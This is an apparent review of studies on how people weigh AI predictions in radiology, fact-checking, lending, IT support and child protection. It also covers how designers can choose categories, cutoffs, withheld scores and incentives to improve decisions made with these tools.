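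This second error can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition and the AI predicts 30% for one of them. For someone who knows nothing else about the patient, that prediction is evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4. But suppose a radiologist has already noticed a suspicious shadow on the X-ray and put the probability at 40%. If the AI normally gives even higher predictions for X-rays with such a shadow, its 30% is weak evidence against the condition, and she should lower her estimate. With the weights above and no allowance for the overlap, she would raise it to 47%. The radiologists also raised their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, though a correct reading would have lowered them.

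The researchers also sorted cases by what someone who ignored the overlap would do.

| How that person's estimate would move | Share of cases | Change in radiologists' average error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 24.7% | −11.1 points |
| In the right direction, but perhaps too far | 53.8% | +3.3 points |
| In the wrong direction | 21.5% | +4.3 points |

These changes add up to almost exactly zero when weighted by the share of cases. The AI seemed useless on average because large gains in a quarter of cases offset smaller losses in the rest.

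The evidence that radiologists undervalued the AI relative to themselves is weaker. When the researchers first corrected the radiologists' own estimates for poor calibration, the weights became 0.59 on the AI and 0.62 on the radiologist. On these figures, radiologists still responded too little to the AI, but they gave their own judgement only slightly more weight than the AI's. The model in which they ignored the overlap still fitted best. Also, only 16% of those who answered a final survey thought the AI was inaccurate.

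The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019 trained on about 224,000 X-rays. Current tools may be accurate enough to produce the average benefit that CheXpert did not. But any tool that uses the same X-ray as the radiologist will rely on some of the same evidence she does, so greater accuracy won't remove the problem of overlap.

### What the treatment decisions reveal

The radiologists' errors appeared in the probabilities they reported, before deciding what to do. A change in how much they minded each kind of mistake would not explain those errors, so the disappointing result is mainly a failure to update their beliefs correctly.

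Agarwal and colleagues also compared the probabilities with the recommendations to estimate how bad each radiologist considered each mistake. In the median estimate, a false positive was about half as bad as a false negative, which implies recommending follow-up when the risk is above 33%. The estimated thresholds varied widely, with a quarter below about 21% and another quarter above about 56%. Two radiologists who agree that a patient has a 40% chance of a condition could therefore make opposite recommendations without either misreading the evidence.

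These estimates don't show whether the AI changed anyone's threshold, because the researchers assumed that each radiologist weighed false positives against false negatives the same way with and without it. The setting also removed much of the pressure that might change a threshold. The patients had already received their diagnoses, so a radiologist who ignored the AI could not harm anyone or face a lawsuit.

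### Fact-checkers who overrated their own research

People can also give predictions too little weight because they trust their own judgment too much. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. In July 2024, 1,501 members of the public in the United States each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw a probability from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had no web access in this experiment. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities to make them well calibrated. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and could win another $20 for giving accurate probabilities.

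Participants judged 73.5% of the statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while copying it would have been no better than tossing a coin. But when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

Participants were much too sure of their own conclusions. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they called certainly true, 16% were false. They might also have underrated the AI.

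In a second experiment, in September 2024, 2,000 new participants judged some statements with the AI's probability and others without it. The researchers used the judgments made without it to measure how informative participants' own research was. They could then compare how strongly participants responded to their own findings and to the AI with how strongly they should have responded.

Correcting people's overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Using all the information perfectly would have raised it by 2.2. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information the same way.

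The fact-checkers gave the AI a weight of 0.8 and their own findings a weight of 1.6, on the scale used for the radiologists. Suppose half of all statements are true. A fact-checker's research justifies a 70% probability that a statement is true, and an independent AI puts it at 30%. The two cancel out, so the right answer is 50%. With the fact-checkers' weights, she would say 66%. With the radiologists' original weights, 0.26 and 0.87, she would say 63%. Both answers are too close to her own 70%, the first because she overrates her own research and the second mostly because she neglects the AI.

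The researchers suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs do the opposite. But the studies also used different methods. The fact-checking study measured how informative people's own findings were, whereas the main radiology estimates used the radiologists' stated probabilities without correcting them. Correcting those probabilities made the radiologists' two weights nearly equal, so the contrast between professionals and amateurs may be smaller than it looks.

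People also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's probability was 0% or 100% than when it was 50%. This is partly sensible, because there is less to gain from checking an answer that is very likely to be right. Overall, seeing the AI's probabilities reduced effort by roughly a tenth and hardly affected the quality of people's own findings. The main exception was statements that the AI gave less than a 25% probability of being true. For these, the chance that a participant's own research would lead to the right answer fell by 2.7 percentage points.

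Giving predictions too little weight reduces accuracy more as AI improves. The August 2026 version of the study also tested the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol, which correctly judged 86.4% of the statements when it could search the web. If people responded to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's, they would judge 83.0% correctly, 3.4 percentage points below the model alone. With GPT-4o, people were slightly more accurate than the model alone. The 83.0% figure is calculated from people's responses to GPT-4o, and they might trust the newer model more.

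### Who gains from an AI's help

If overconfidence makes people underuse good advice, those who know their own limits should gain more from it. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, using the same kind of age-guessing task as Kovach and colleagues. Each of 732 participants judged 160 photographs. A random 493 of them saw an AI's probability for half of the photographs, and the other participants never saw it. Those with the AI knew that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

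Answers on the photographs without AI help showed each person's ability, meaning the share of faces they judged correctly, and how closely their average confidence matched that share. Someone who is 80% confident on average but right only 65% of the time is overconfident by 15 percentage points. About four in five people were overconfident without AI help.

The AI raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from about 65.5%. The next table, calculated from the researchers' estimates, shows the gain for people one standard deviation above or below average on each measure.

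| | Knows own accuracy well | Knows own accuracy poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Low ability | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| High ability | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People with low ability gain more from an AI's help because they have more room to improve, but they gain most if they realise that they need it. Caplin and colleagues found that overconfident people lost out most when the AI was right, presumably because they stuck to their own answers, while less confident people lost out most when it was wrong. Even with the AI's help, 68% of participants did worse than they would have by copying its answers.

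The AI also narrowed the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles, from 5.8 points to 3.9. Caplin and colleagues calculate that the gap would have been 2.3 points if everyone had known their own accuracy perfectly, because the least able people were also among the worst judges of how well they were doing.

Nobody assigned participants their level of self-knowledge, so a related trait could explain part of the difference. General intelligence probably doesn't explain it, since adjusting for reasoning test scores hardly changed the result. A stronger test would train people to judge their own accuracy and then measure how they use advice.

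### Expecting an AI to struggle where people struggle

To use advice well, people also need to know when the adviser is likely to be right. They can usually assume that a human adviser who fails an easy problem will fail a hard one. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people assume the same about AI, even when it isn't true.

Researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 a set of 414 school mathematics problems. It solved 82% of them, compared with 67% for the average person. Other participants then predicted whether the AI or a person would solve particular problems. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, they lowered the expected chance of success by about 3 points for the AI and 6.5 points for a person. They therefore expected the AI's success to depend about half as much as a person's on how hard people found a problem, but the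 AI's success was unrelated to that difficulty.

People also drew the wrong conclusions from the AI's successes and failures. They lost more confidence in it after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and they gained more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. A technician who reasons like this might stop trusting a breakdown predictor because it missed an obvious coolant leak, even if it is very good at finding faults she can't see.

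The same reasoning can make people rely on an AI too much. In another experiment, people chose between a human and an AI to solve easy and hard problems. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best plan was to give humans the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Participants made 60 practice choices and saw the result each time. Even so, 34% of those who dealt with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers ended up choosing the AI for both kinds of problem, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as an impersonal "black box".

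In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents useless answers from a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were not. For example, if a parent asked which car seat to buy, a humanlike mistake might be to explain where to install one, and a less humanlike mistake might be to talk about baby food. Of the parents who saw the less humanlike mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw the humanlike ones.

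ChatGPT 3.5 is far behind current models, so we can infer little about what AI can do now from its results on these problems. The experiments are more useful as evidence of how people generalise from an AI's mistakes, which will matter as long as a tool's strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's.

### Why novices and experts both reject good advice

Experience should help people notice when a tool is wrong, but it can also make them too ready to overrule it. Allen and Choudhury argue in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience* that advice is most useful to people with moderate experience, because skill grows quickly at first and then levels off, while reluctance to accept advice keeps growing.

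They tested this with IT support workers who solved technical problems that other staff had reported. Each worker handled some problems in the usual way and others with a tool that listed the most likely solutions. Only workers with moderate experience solved significantly more problems with the tool than without it.

Records of how people used the tool showed that both the least and the most experienced workers often ignored correct advice. Allen and Choudhury concluded from further analysis and interviews that the two groups did so for different reasons. The newer workers couldn't tell whether a suggestion was good or work out how to use it. The most experienced workers were best able to judge the suggestions, but they believed they understood the company's systems better than the tool did. They also felt more accountable if applying its solution broke something else.

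These workers' sense of accountability is a preference that made them less willing to follow the tool, because a mistake felt worse when they had taken its advice. The fear of ignoring advice that McLaughlin and Spiess modelled has the opposite effect. Suppose a failed repair to a server costs $1,000, a successful one saves $1,000, and a worker thinks the tool's solution has a 60% chance of working. Using it is worth $200 on average. If having to explain a failure caused by the tool would feel like losing another $1,000, using it is worth −$200 to him, so he rejects the advice even though he thinks it is probably right.

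### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers often describe these patterns with two older labels. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported that members of the public gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person, a pattern that became known as "algorithm appreciation".

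Both findings can be true of the same person. Suppose someone's final estimate gives 70% of the weight to her first guess, 20% to an algorithm and 10% to a colleague. She seems averse to algorithms if we compare the algorithm's weight with that of her own guess, but appreciative of them if we compare it with the colleague's. Allen and Choudhury describe a similar pattern in the 2019 study, where national security professionals discounted advice from both algorithms and people and made worse forecasts as a result. This looks more like confidence in their own judgement than dislike of algorithms.

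Later work explains why the same people might move between aversion and appreciation. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest their results could help explain both, since people become too pessimistic about an AI when it fails at something easy and too optimistic when it succeeds at something hard. The labels describe whether people give an algorithm too little or too much weight, but not why. The fact-checkers, for example, under-responded to the AI mainly because they overrated themselves, which they could have done whatever they thought of algorithms.

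### When a better tool makes people less careful

People can also rely on a tool too much because they stop checking it. In 2022, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported that recruiters worked less carefully when they had a better AI, and called this "falling asleep at the wheel". According to a summary by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, more precise AI assessments reduced effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with the less precise AI.

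Susan Athey and colleagues had already developed a theory of how this could happen in 2020. Attention is costly, and the better the AI is, the less there is to gain from paying attention. Suppose a recruiter can accept the AI's verdict on an applicant or read the application carefully. Careful reading catches 80% of the AI's mistakes and takes effort that she values at $10. Each mistake that gets through costs her $100 in lost bonuses and embarrassment. Reading is worth the effort only if

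AI's error rate × 80% × $100 > $10,

which means only if the AI is wrong more than 12.5% of the time.

| AI's accuracy | Value of reading carefully | What the recruiter does | Mistakes per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | $12.00 | Reads carefully | 3 |
| 90% | $8.00 | Accepts the AI's verdict | 10 |
| 98% | $1.60 | Accepts the AI's verdict | 2 |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 85% to 90% more than triples the number of mistakes, and only an AI that is right more than 97% of the time does better than the original combination of the recruiter and the 85% AI. The recruiter isn't misjudging anything, because her average cost per applicant falls from $13 ($10 of effort and $3 of mistakes) to $10. The employer, who cares about the mistakes but not about her effort, is worse off.

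The size of this effect varies. Fact-checkers reduced their effort by only about a tenth and lost very little accuracy, perhaps because they earned money for each correct answer. Tennis umpires, who had to decide before they saw Hawk-Eye's output, showed no sign of carelessness.

People can also rely too much on a tool because they overestimate what it can do. Dreyfuss and Raux cite a 2023 experiment in which Dell'Acqua and other researchers gave consultants access to GPT-4. The consultants became less productive when they did not realise that a task was beyond the AI's abilities. A bonus for careful checking would help the recruiter in the example, but might not help a consultant who sees no reason to check.

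### A risk score whose influence faded

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, but people may use a tool at work for years. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) followed a child protection agency in a large western US county for nearly two years after it introduced a risk score.

The agency's teams meet to discuss reports of possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to take no action, open an informal assessment or start a formal investigation for each one. From December 2021, they could see a score from 1 to 20 based on the chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. For technical reasons, the score was available in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

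Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score made teams less likely to pursue low-risk reports and more likely to choose the informal assessment for those they did pursue. Decisions about higher-risk reports did not change. The effects were modest, appeared mainly in the first months, and then weakened. The researchers suggest that the agency's routines and its workers' discretion limited the score's influence.

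The evidence for even these modest effects is fairly weak. The researchers did not have reliable records of which reports went to morning and afternoon meetings before the score was introduced, so they couldn't properly check whether the two had already differed. Once the score was in use, morning teams pursued 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, although their reports had the same average risk score. A simple comparison suggests that teams using the score pursued more low-risk reports, and only the adjusted estimates show a decrease.

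If the fading is real, workers may have stopped paying attention to the score once it was no longer new. Or they may have decided that it wasn't very relevant, since it is based mostly on a family's history and doesn't account for the current allegation, which the law requires them to consider. In that case, giving the score less weight could have been an improvement.

Workers may instead have learned from the score. They sign up for different meetings from one month to the next, so someone who learned at a morning meeting which family histories lead to low scores could use that knowledge at an afternoon one. The gap between morning and afternoon decisions would then shrink even if the score had permanently changed how people judged risk. To tell these explanations apart, the agency could ask workers to estimate risk before they see the score and check whether their estimates become more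 accurate over time.

### Beliefs, preferences and effort

The evidence suggests three kinds of cause: effort, beliefs, and how people weigh the costs. Effort is separate from the other two because it determines how much people know about a case before they form a belief or weigh the costs.

| Kind of cause | Why people give a prediction too little weight | Why people give it too much weight | How to check |
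|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | They overrate their own judgement or underrate the tool | They count shared evidence twice or expect the tool to be good at everything | Ask for a probability before and after the prediction, and compare both with the outcome |
| Preferences | They fear blame for harm caused by following the tool | They fear blame for ignoring it | Keep the prediction the same and change who reviews the decision |
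| Effort | They lack the time or skill to work out what the prediction means | They stop examining cases for themselves | Record the time spent on each case, and include some cases where the tool is known to be wrong |

More than one cause can affect the same person, as with the experienced IT workers, who both trusted their own understanding and feared blame. One cause can also make another harder to detect. Suppose a hospital finds that its radiologists overrule an AI too often and starts questioning them whenever they do. The override rate will probably fall. But if the radiologists were overrating their own judgement, they will still overrate it, and they may now also follow the AI when they have good reason to think it is wrong.

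## Choosing what to show the operator

The hospital could have changed what its radiologists see instead of questioning them. It could have replaced exact probabilities with categories, left out the AI's uncertain findings, or let the AI decide some scans alone. The right choice depends on why people use the predictions badly, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse.

### When a category beats a score

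Replacing a score with a category can help someone who under-responds to the score, but not someone who reads it correctly, because the category contains less information.

Suppose a technician looks after 100 trucks that seem alike to her, with an average risk of breakdown of 8%. A repair costs $600 and a breakdown $5,000, so her threshold for repair is 12%. The tool can distinguish between the trucks, but her estimate moves only halfway from 8% towards the risk the tool indicates. The table compares showing her exact scores with showing her only "High" for trucks above 12% and "Low" for the rest. She knows that the "High" trucks have an average risk of 22%.

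| Trucks | True risk | Her estimate after the exact score | Her estimate after the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2% | 5% | 5% ("Low") |
| 20 | 15% | 11.5% | 15% ("High") |
| 10 | 36% | 22% | 15% ("High") |

With exact scores, she repairs only the ten riskiest trucks, and repairs and breakdowns together cost $28,000. With categories, she repairs all 30 "High" trucks and the total falls to $25,000, the same as for a technician who takes the scores at face value. She would have repaired the 36% trucks anyway, but grouping the 15% trucks with them leads her to see the 15% trucks as risky enough to repair too.

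Showing the category can also lead to worse decisions than showing exact scores. If she moved her estimate only a quarter of the way toward the prediction, "High" would raise it to 11.5%. She would then repair nothing, at a cost of $40,000. With exact scores, she would still repair the ten riskiest trucks. The same thing would happen if she moved halfway but a repair cost $900, which would put her threshold at 18%. A category suits only one threshold, so it works best when the costs are similar in every case.

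### Where to put the cutoff

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, worked out where a designer should divide the scores. They prove, under mild conditions, that if the designer knew what the person had already seen, the best message would say only which of two groups the score falls in. This message would be better than the exact score whenever the person misreads scores.

Designers rarely know that much, so the people who receive a yes-or-no message will be of three kinds: those whose own information leads them to act regardless of the message, those whose own information leads them not to act regardless of it, and those who follow it. A small change in the cutoff changes the message for cases near it, which alters only the followers' decisions. It also changes what "yes" and "no" mean, and therefore who follows the message.

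If few people switch between following and not following, the designer can ignore the second effect. If the followers also resemble everyone else, the best cutoff is close to what Dreyfuss and Hoong call the AI-only boundary. This is the score at which someone with no other information would be indifferent between acting and not acting. The boundary is 12% when a repair costs $600 and a breakdown costs $5,000, and 50% when both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

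The designer doesn't need to know whether people under-respond, over-respond or double-count. Each bias can make people act on the wrong side of the boundary, and a split at the boundary can correct it. The exception is someone who under-responds very strongly, who needs a higher cutoff so that "yes" indicates a higher risk. In the truck example, a "High" category containing only the ten trucks at 36% would get the more stubborn technician to repair them.

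### Loan specialists with simpler signals

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested the cutoff on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit, after practicing on ten. For each one, they saw the loan size, the applicant's age, income and time in their current job, and three credit scores. An AI trained on about 300,000 past applicants had all this information and more, and it estimated the chance that the applicant would repay on time.

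Every specialist worked under five conditions in random order, with ten applications in each. They earned ten cents for each correct approval or denial, so the AI-only boundary was 50%.

| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| The AI's probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether the probability was above 50% | 73.8% |
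| Whether the probability was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cutoff beat the exact probability by four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to seven. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster per application. The other two cutoffs did no better than the application alone, so simplicity by itself doesn't explain the gain.

Most of the improvement came from approving good applicants whom specialists would otherwise have turned down, especially when the specialists' own estimate of repayment was between 34% and 66%. Most specialists approved applicants when their stated probability of repayment was above 50% and denied them when it was below. This suggests that their mistakes came from their beliefs about repayment and not from an unusual threshold.

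But the messages began with "Yes" or "No", so specialists may have read them as recommendations. That would also explain the results, since following a "Yes" at 30% or a "No" at 70% leads to more mistakes than following either message at 50%.

The specialists had no useful information that the AI lacked. Following its probabilities exactly would have given 82% accuracy, so the simpler message closed only about a third of the gap. A lender that could legally automate the decision would have done better. People who do have information of their own may need the exact score to combine with it.

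That may be why simplifying the AI's probabilities did not help the fact-checkers, who, unlike the AI, could search the web. In the second experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, people were right 72.5% of the time when they saw one of three average probabilities and 72.3% when they saw the exact probability. The two studies also differ in other ways, including the participants' expertise and the wording of the messages.

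A single cutoff may not suit everyone either. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from each specialist's past decisions that 30% of specialists would do best with the 70% cutoff and 15% with the 30% cutoff. They predict that personal cutoffs, which this experiment did not test, would add another 2.5 points. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, proves that biased updating is hardest to correct by redesigning what people see in the decisions where information is most valuable to someone who reads it properly.

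### When people are afraid to overrule the tool

A "High" label may persuade a technician who under-responds, but she can also be blamed for ignoring it. McLaughlin and Spiess consider what a tool should show someone who fears that blame.

In one example with signals H and M, the outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1. A missed problem counts as a loss of 3 and a needless precaution as a loss of 1. The machine's best cutoff on M is 0.25 when it decides alone, but 0.5 when it advises someone who feels no extra loss.

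The two cutoffs differ because advice matters only to people who might follow it. When M is exactly 0.25, the overall chance of a bad outcome is 25%, and playing safe and taking the risk are equally good choices for an AI deciding alone. But people with H above about 0.81 will play safe whatever the advice, and people with H below about 0.19 will take the risk. Among those in between, the chance of a bad outcome is only 10%, so advice to play safe would be too cautious. The AI-only boundary is a poor guide here because it's based on the risk across everyone, which is higher than the risk among people who would follow the advice.

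Fear of overruling the tool changes the best cutoff again. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, under some regularity conditions and for small extra losses, the tool should less often give the advice that people follow too closely. If people are too afraid to overrule a "safe" label, the tool should label some borderline cases "risky" instead.

They also consider a third, neutral message for uncertain cases. It gives the person the useful information that the machine's signal is in the middle, without giving her any advice to disobey. The next table, calculated from their example, shows the organisation's expected loss under each design. As before, Δ_II is the extra loss from a wrong decision made against "safe" advice, and Δ_I is the extra loss from one made against "risky" advice.

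| Design | No extra losses | Δ_II = 4, Δ_I = 0 | Both extra losses 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two messages, cutoff at 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| Two messages, best cutoff | 0.188 | 0.195 | 0.251 |
| Three messages, best cutoffs | 0.125 | 0.128 | 0.150 |

Adjusting the cutoff for fear reduces the loss very little. When Δ_II is 4 and Δ_I is 0, the best cutoff moves only from 0.50 to 0.52, and the benefit is too small to show in the table. The neutral message helps much more, reducing the loss by a third when there is no fear and by 40% when both extra losses are 4. With both at 4, the tool should show the neutral message in 40% of cases instead of 33%.

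### Leaving some scores blank

A tool that shows exact scores can't add information by staying neutral, but its makers can withhold some scores. McLaughlin and Spiess give an example of what withholding scores can achieve, in which the person reads any score above 50% as implied advice to choose the safer option.

Scores close to 50% do the most damage for the least benefit. She learns little from them that she wouldn't assume without a score, but a score just above 50% pressures her to make the cautious choice. McLaughlin and Spiess show that withholding scores in a narrow band around 50% improves her decisions. In this example, the best symmetrical band to withhold runs from about 40% to 60%.

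| What she sees | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| No scores | 0.375 |
| All scores | 0.349 |
| All scores except those from 40% to 60% | 0.340 |
| All scores, if she had no fear of overruling them | 0.333 |

Withholding the scores in the band increases the loss by 0.003 because the operator has less information, but reduces it by 0.011 because the pressure is removed. Withholding a wider band would add more loss than it removed, and hiding every score would be worse than showing them all.

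These results come from mathematics, not from trials with real users, and they assume that users treat the neutral message as neutral. A technician may take a blank screen as permission to leave a truck alone, just as the absence of an alert may give her an excuse. A message such as "uncertain: please inspect" would be harder to use that way.

McLaughlin and Spiess also point out that if people read exact scores correctly, adding an explicit recommendation can only distort their decisions. But replacing the exact score with something close to a recommendation helped the loan specialists. So a designer who doesn't know whether people misread scores or fear them could easily choose the wrong display.

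### Deciding which cases people should see

Some people do worse than the AI on cases where it is confident, because they trust their own research too much or stop working carefully. An organisation can respond by letting the AI decide those cases and giving people the rest. Agarwal and colleagues devised a way to choose the dividing lines, which needs two measurements:

- how often people are right when they see each AI probability x, which they call V(x)
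- how often the AI gives each probability.

If the probabilities are well calibrated, they also give the AI's own accuracy. At a probability of 90% it would answer "true" and be right 90% of the time, and at 20% it would answer "false" and be right 80% of the time. The AI should decide alone wherever this accuracy is higher than V(x).

The designer doesn't need a full model of behaviour because V(x) already includes its effects. If people are right 79% of the time when they see 81%, the designer can choose what to show without knowing whether overconfidence, distrust or laziness lowered their accuracy. The cause would matter for choosing a training course or a bonus.

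The same curve can be used to predict people's accuracy with untested messages, provided that accuracy depends only on the probability a message conveys. Fact-checkers' accuracy, V, was about 73% at a probability of 24%, and 79% at 81%. If a tool merged equal numbers of these two kinds of case and showed their average, 52.5%, people would be right only about 63% of the time, compared with 76% if they saw the two probabilities separately. Merging lowers accuracy wherever the curve bends upwards like this, as it did almost everywhere in the fact-checking data.

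Agarwal and colleagues measured V(x) in their first experiment and used it to predict the accuracy of several policies. They then tested the policies on 2,000 new people.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide and see every probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
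| AI decides confident cases, and people decide the rest with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

Under the best policy, the AI decided alone when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. This policy was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than showing people every probability, and 1.6 points more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. It also cut the average time people spent per statement, across all statements, from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added almost nothing, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work between people and the AI.

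People can add less when the AI is better. For GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, Agarwal and colleagues predict that the best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements but would be only 0.4 points more accurate than the AI alone.

The method is harder to use where no one can find out the right answer, as happens once a technician repairs a truck. In other settings, such as bail, the law may require a person to decide. The assumption behind the predictions was also not exactly true. People working without the AI did better than predicted, probably because statements that are easy for the AI tend to be easy for people too.

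### Changing the incentives instead

If people overreact to advice because they fear blame, their employer could remove the blame instead of changing the display. In the example with withheld scores, this would help more than the best blank band because no information is lost.

A company that questions technicians only when a truck breaks down after an ignored alert gives them a reason to obey every alert. It could instead review a random sample of all decisions, including repairs, and judge each by what the technician knew at the time. Obeying an alert would then no longer protect the technician from blame, and her threshold would return to 12%.

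Rules about giving reasons work in a similar way. If the operator has to fill in a form only when she ignores an alert, the form lowers her threshold for repairing the truck. If she has to fill it in whether or not she repairs the truck, it takes the same effort either way and doesn't change her threshold.

Incentives can also restore effort. For the recruiter with the 90% accurate AI, reading an application carefully was worth $8 and took $10 of effort. A bonus of $50 for each mistake caught raises the benefit to $12, so she starts reading. The employer gains if it values avoiding a mistake at more than $50 and can later find out which verdicts were wrong.

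These remedies have limits too. A hospital can change its audits but not what jurors think, and no audit rule will remove a technician's private dislike of losses. Removing blame also doesn't help someone who misreads the score.

A company that makes reviews cheaper or shifts liability may also need to change the messages it shows operators. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a person who shares the cost of mistakes with the tool's provider and can pay for a closer review. In this model, the best advice focuses on whether a review is worthwhile, and it can give the same message for cases on opposite sides of the usual cutoff.

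The research on displays provides little evidence of how much such changes would achieve in practice. McLaughlin and Spiess support their account of audits and blame with arguments about how institutions work, not with data from a workplace that changed its rules. The mock-juror experiments measured the penalty a doctor might face, but not how doctors would behave without it. Dreyfuss and Hoong paid all their specialists the same way, and Agarwal and colleagues did not vary incentives and information together. A company could vary both by randomly assigning workshops to see either exact scores or categories and, separately, to follow either the old or the new audit rule.

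### When a more forceful alert backfires

Suppose a company's technicians ignore 100 alerts in a row. The managers conclude that the technicians aren't taking the alerts seriously, so they turn the message red, change it to "Repair now" and start questioning anyone whose truck breaks down after an ignored alert.

The managers are partly right. The technicians have not inspected 40 of the trucks and put their risk at 10%, when it is 15%. But they have inspected the other 60 and correctly put the risk at 8%. Their threshold for repair is 12%, so they repair none of the 100. The new message doesn't change their estimates, but they would pay $3,000 to avoid being questioned, so their threshold falls to 7.5%.

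| | Trucks repaired | Repairs and breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Original alert | 0 | $54,000 |
| Forceful alert | 100 | $60,000 |
| Original alert, with technicians' estimates corrected | 40 | $48,000 |

The forceful alert ends the overrides but costs the company $6,000. The technicians now make the 40 repairs they should have been making, but also 60 that they had good reason to skip. Telling them that uninspected trucks with alerts break down 15% of the time would have saved $6,000 instead. Before changing the alert, the managers could have asked the technicians how likely each truck was to break down and whether they had inspected it, then compared the answers with the breakdowns that followed.
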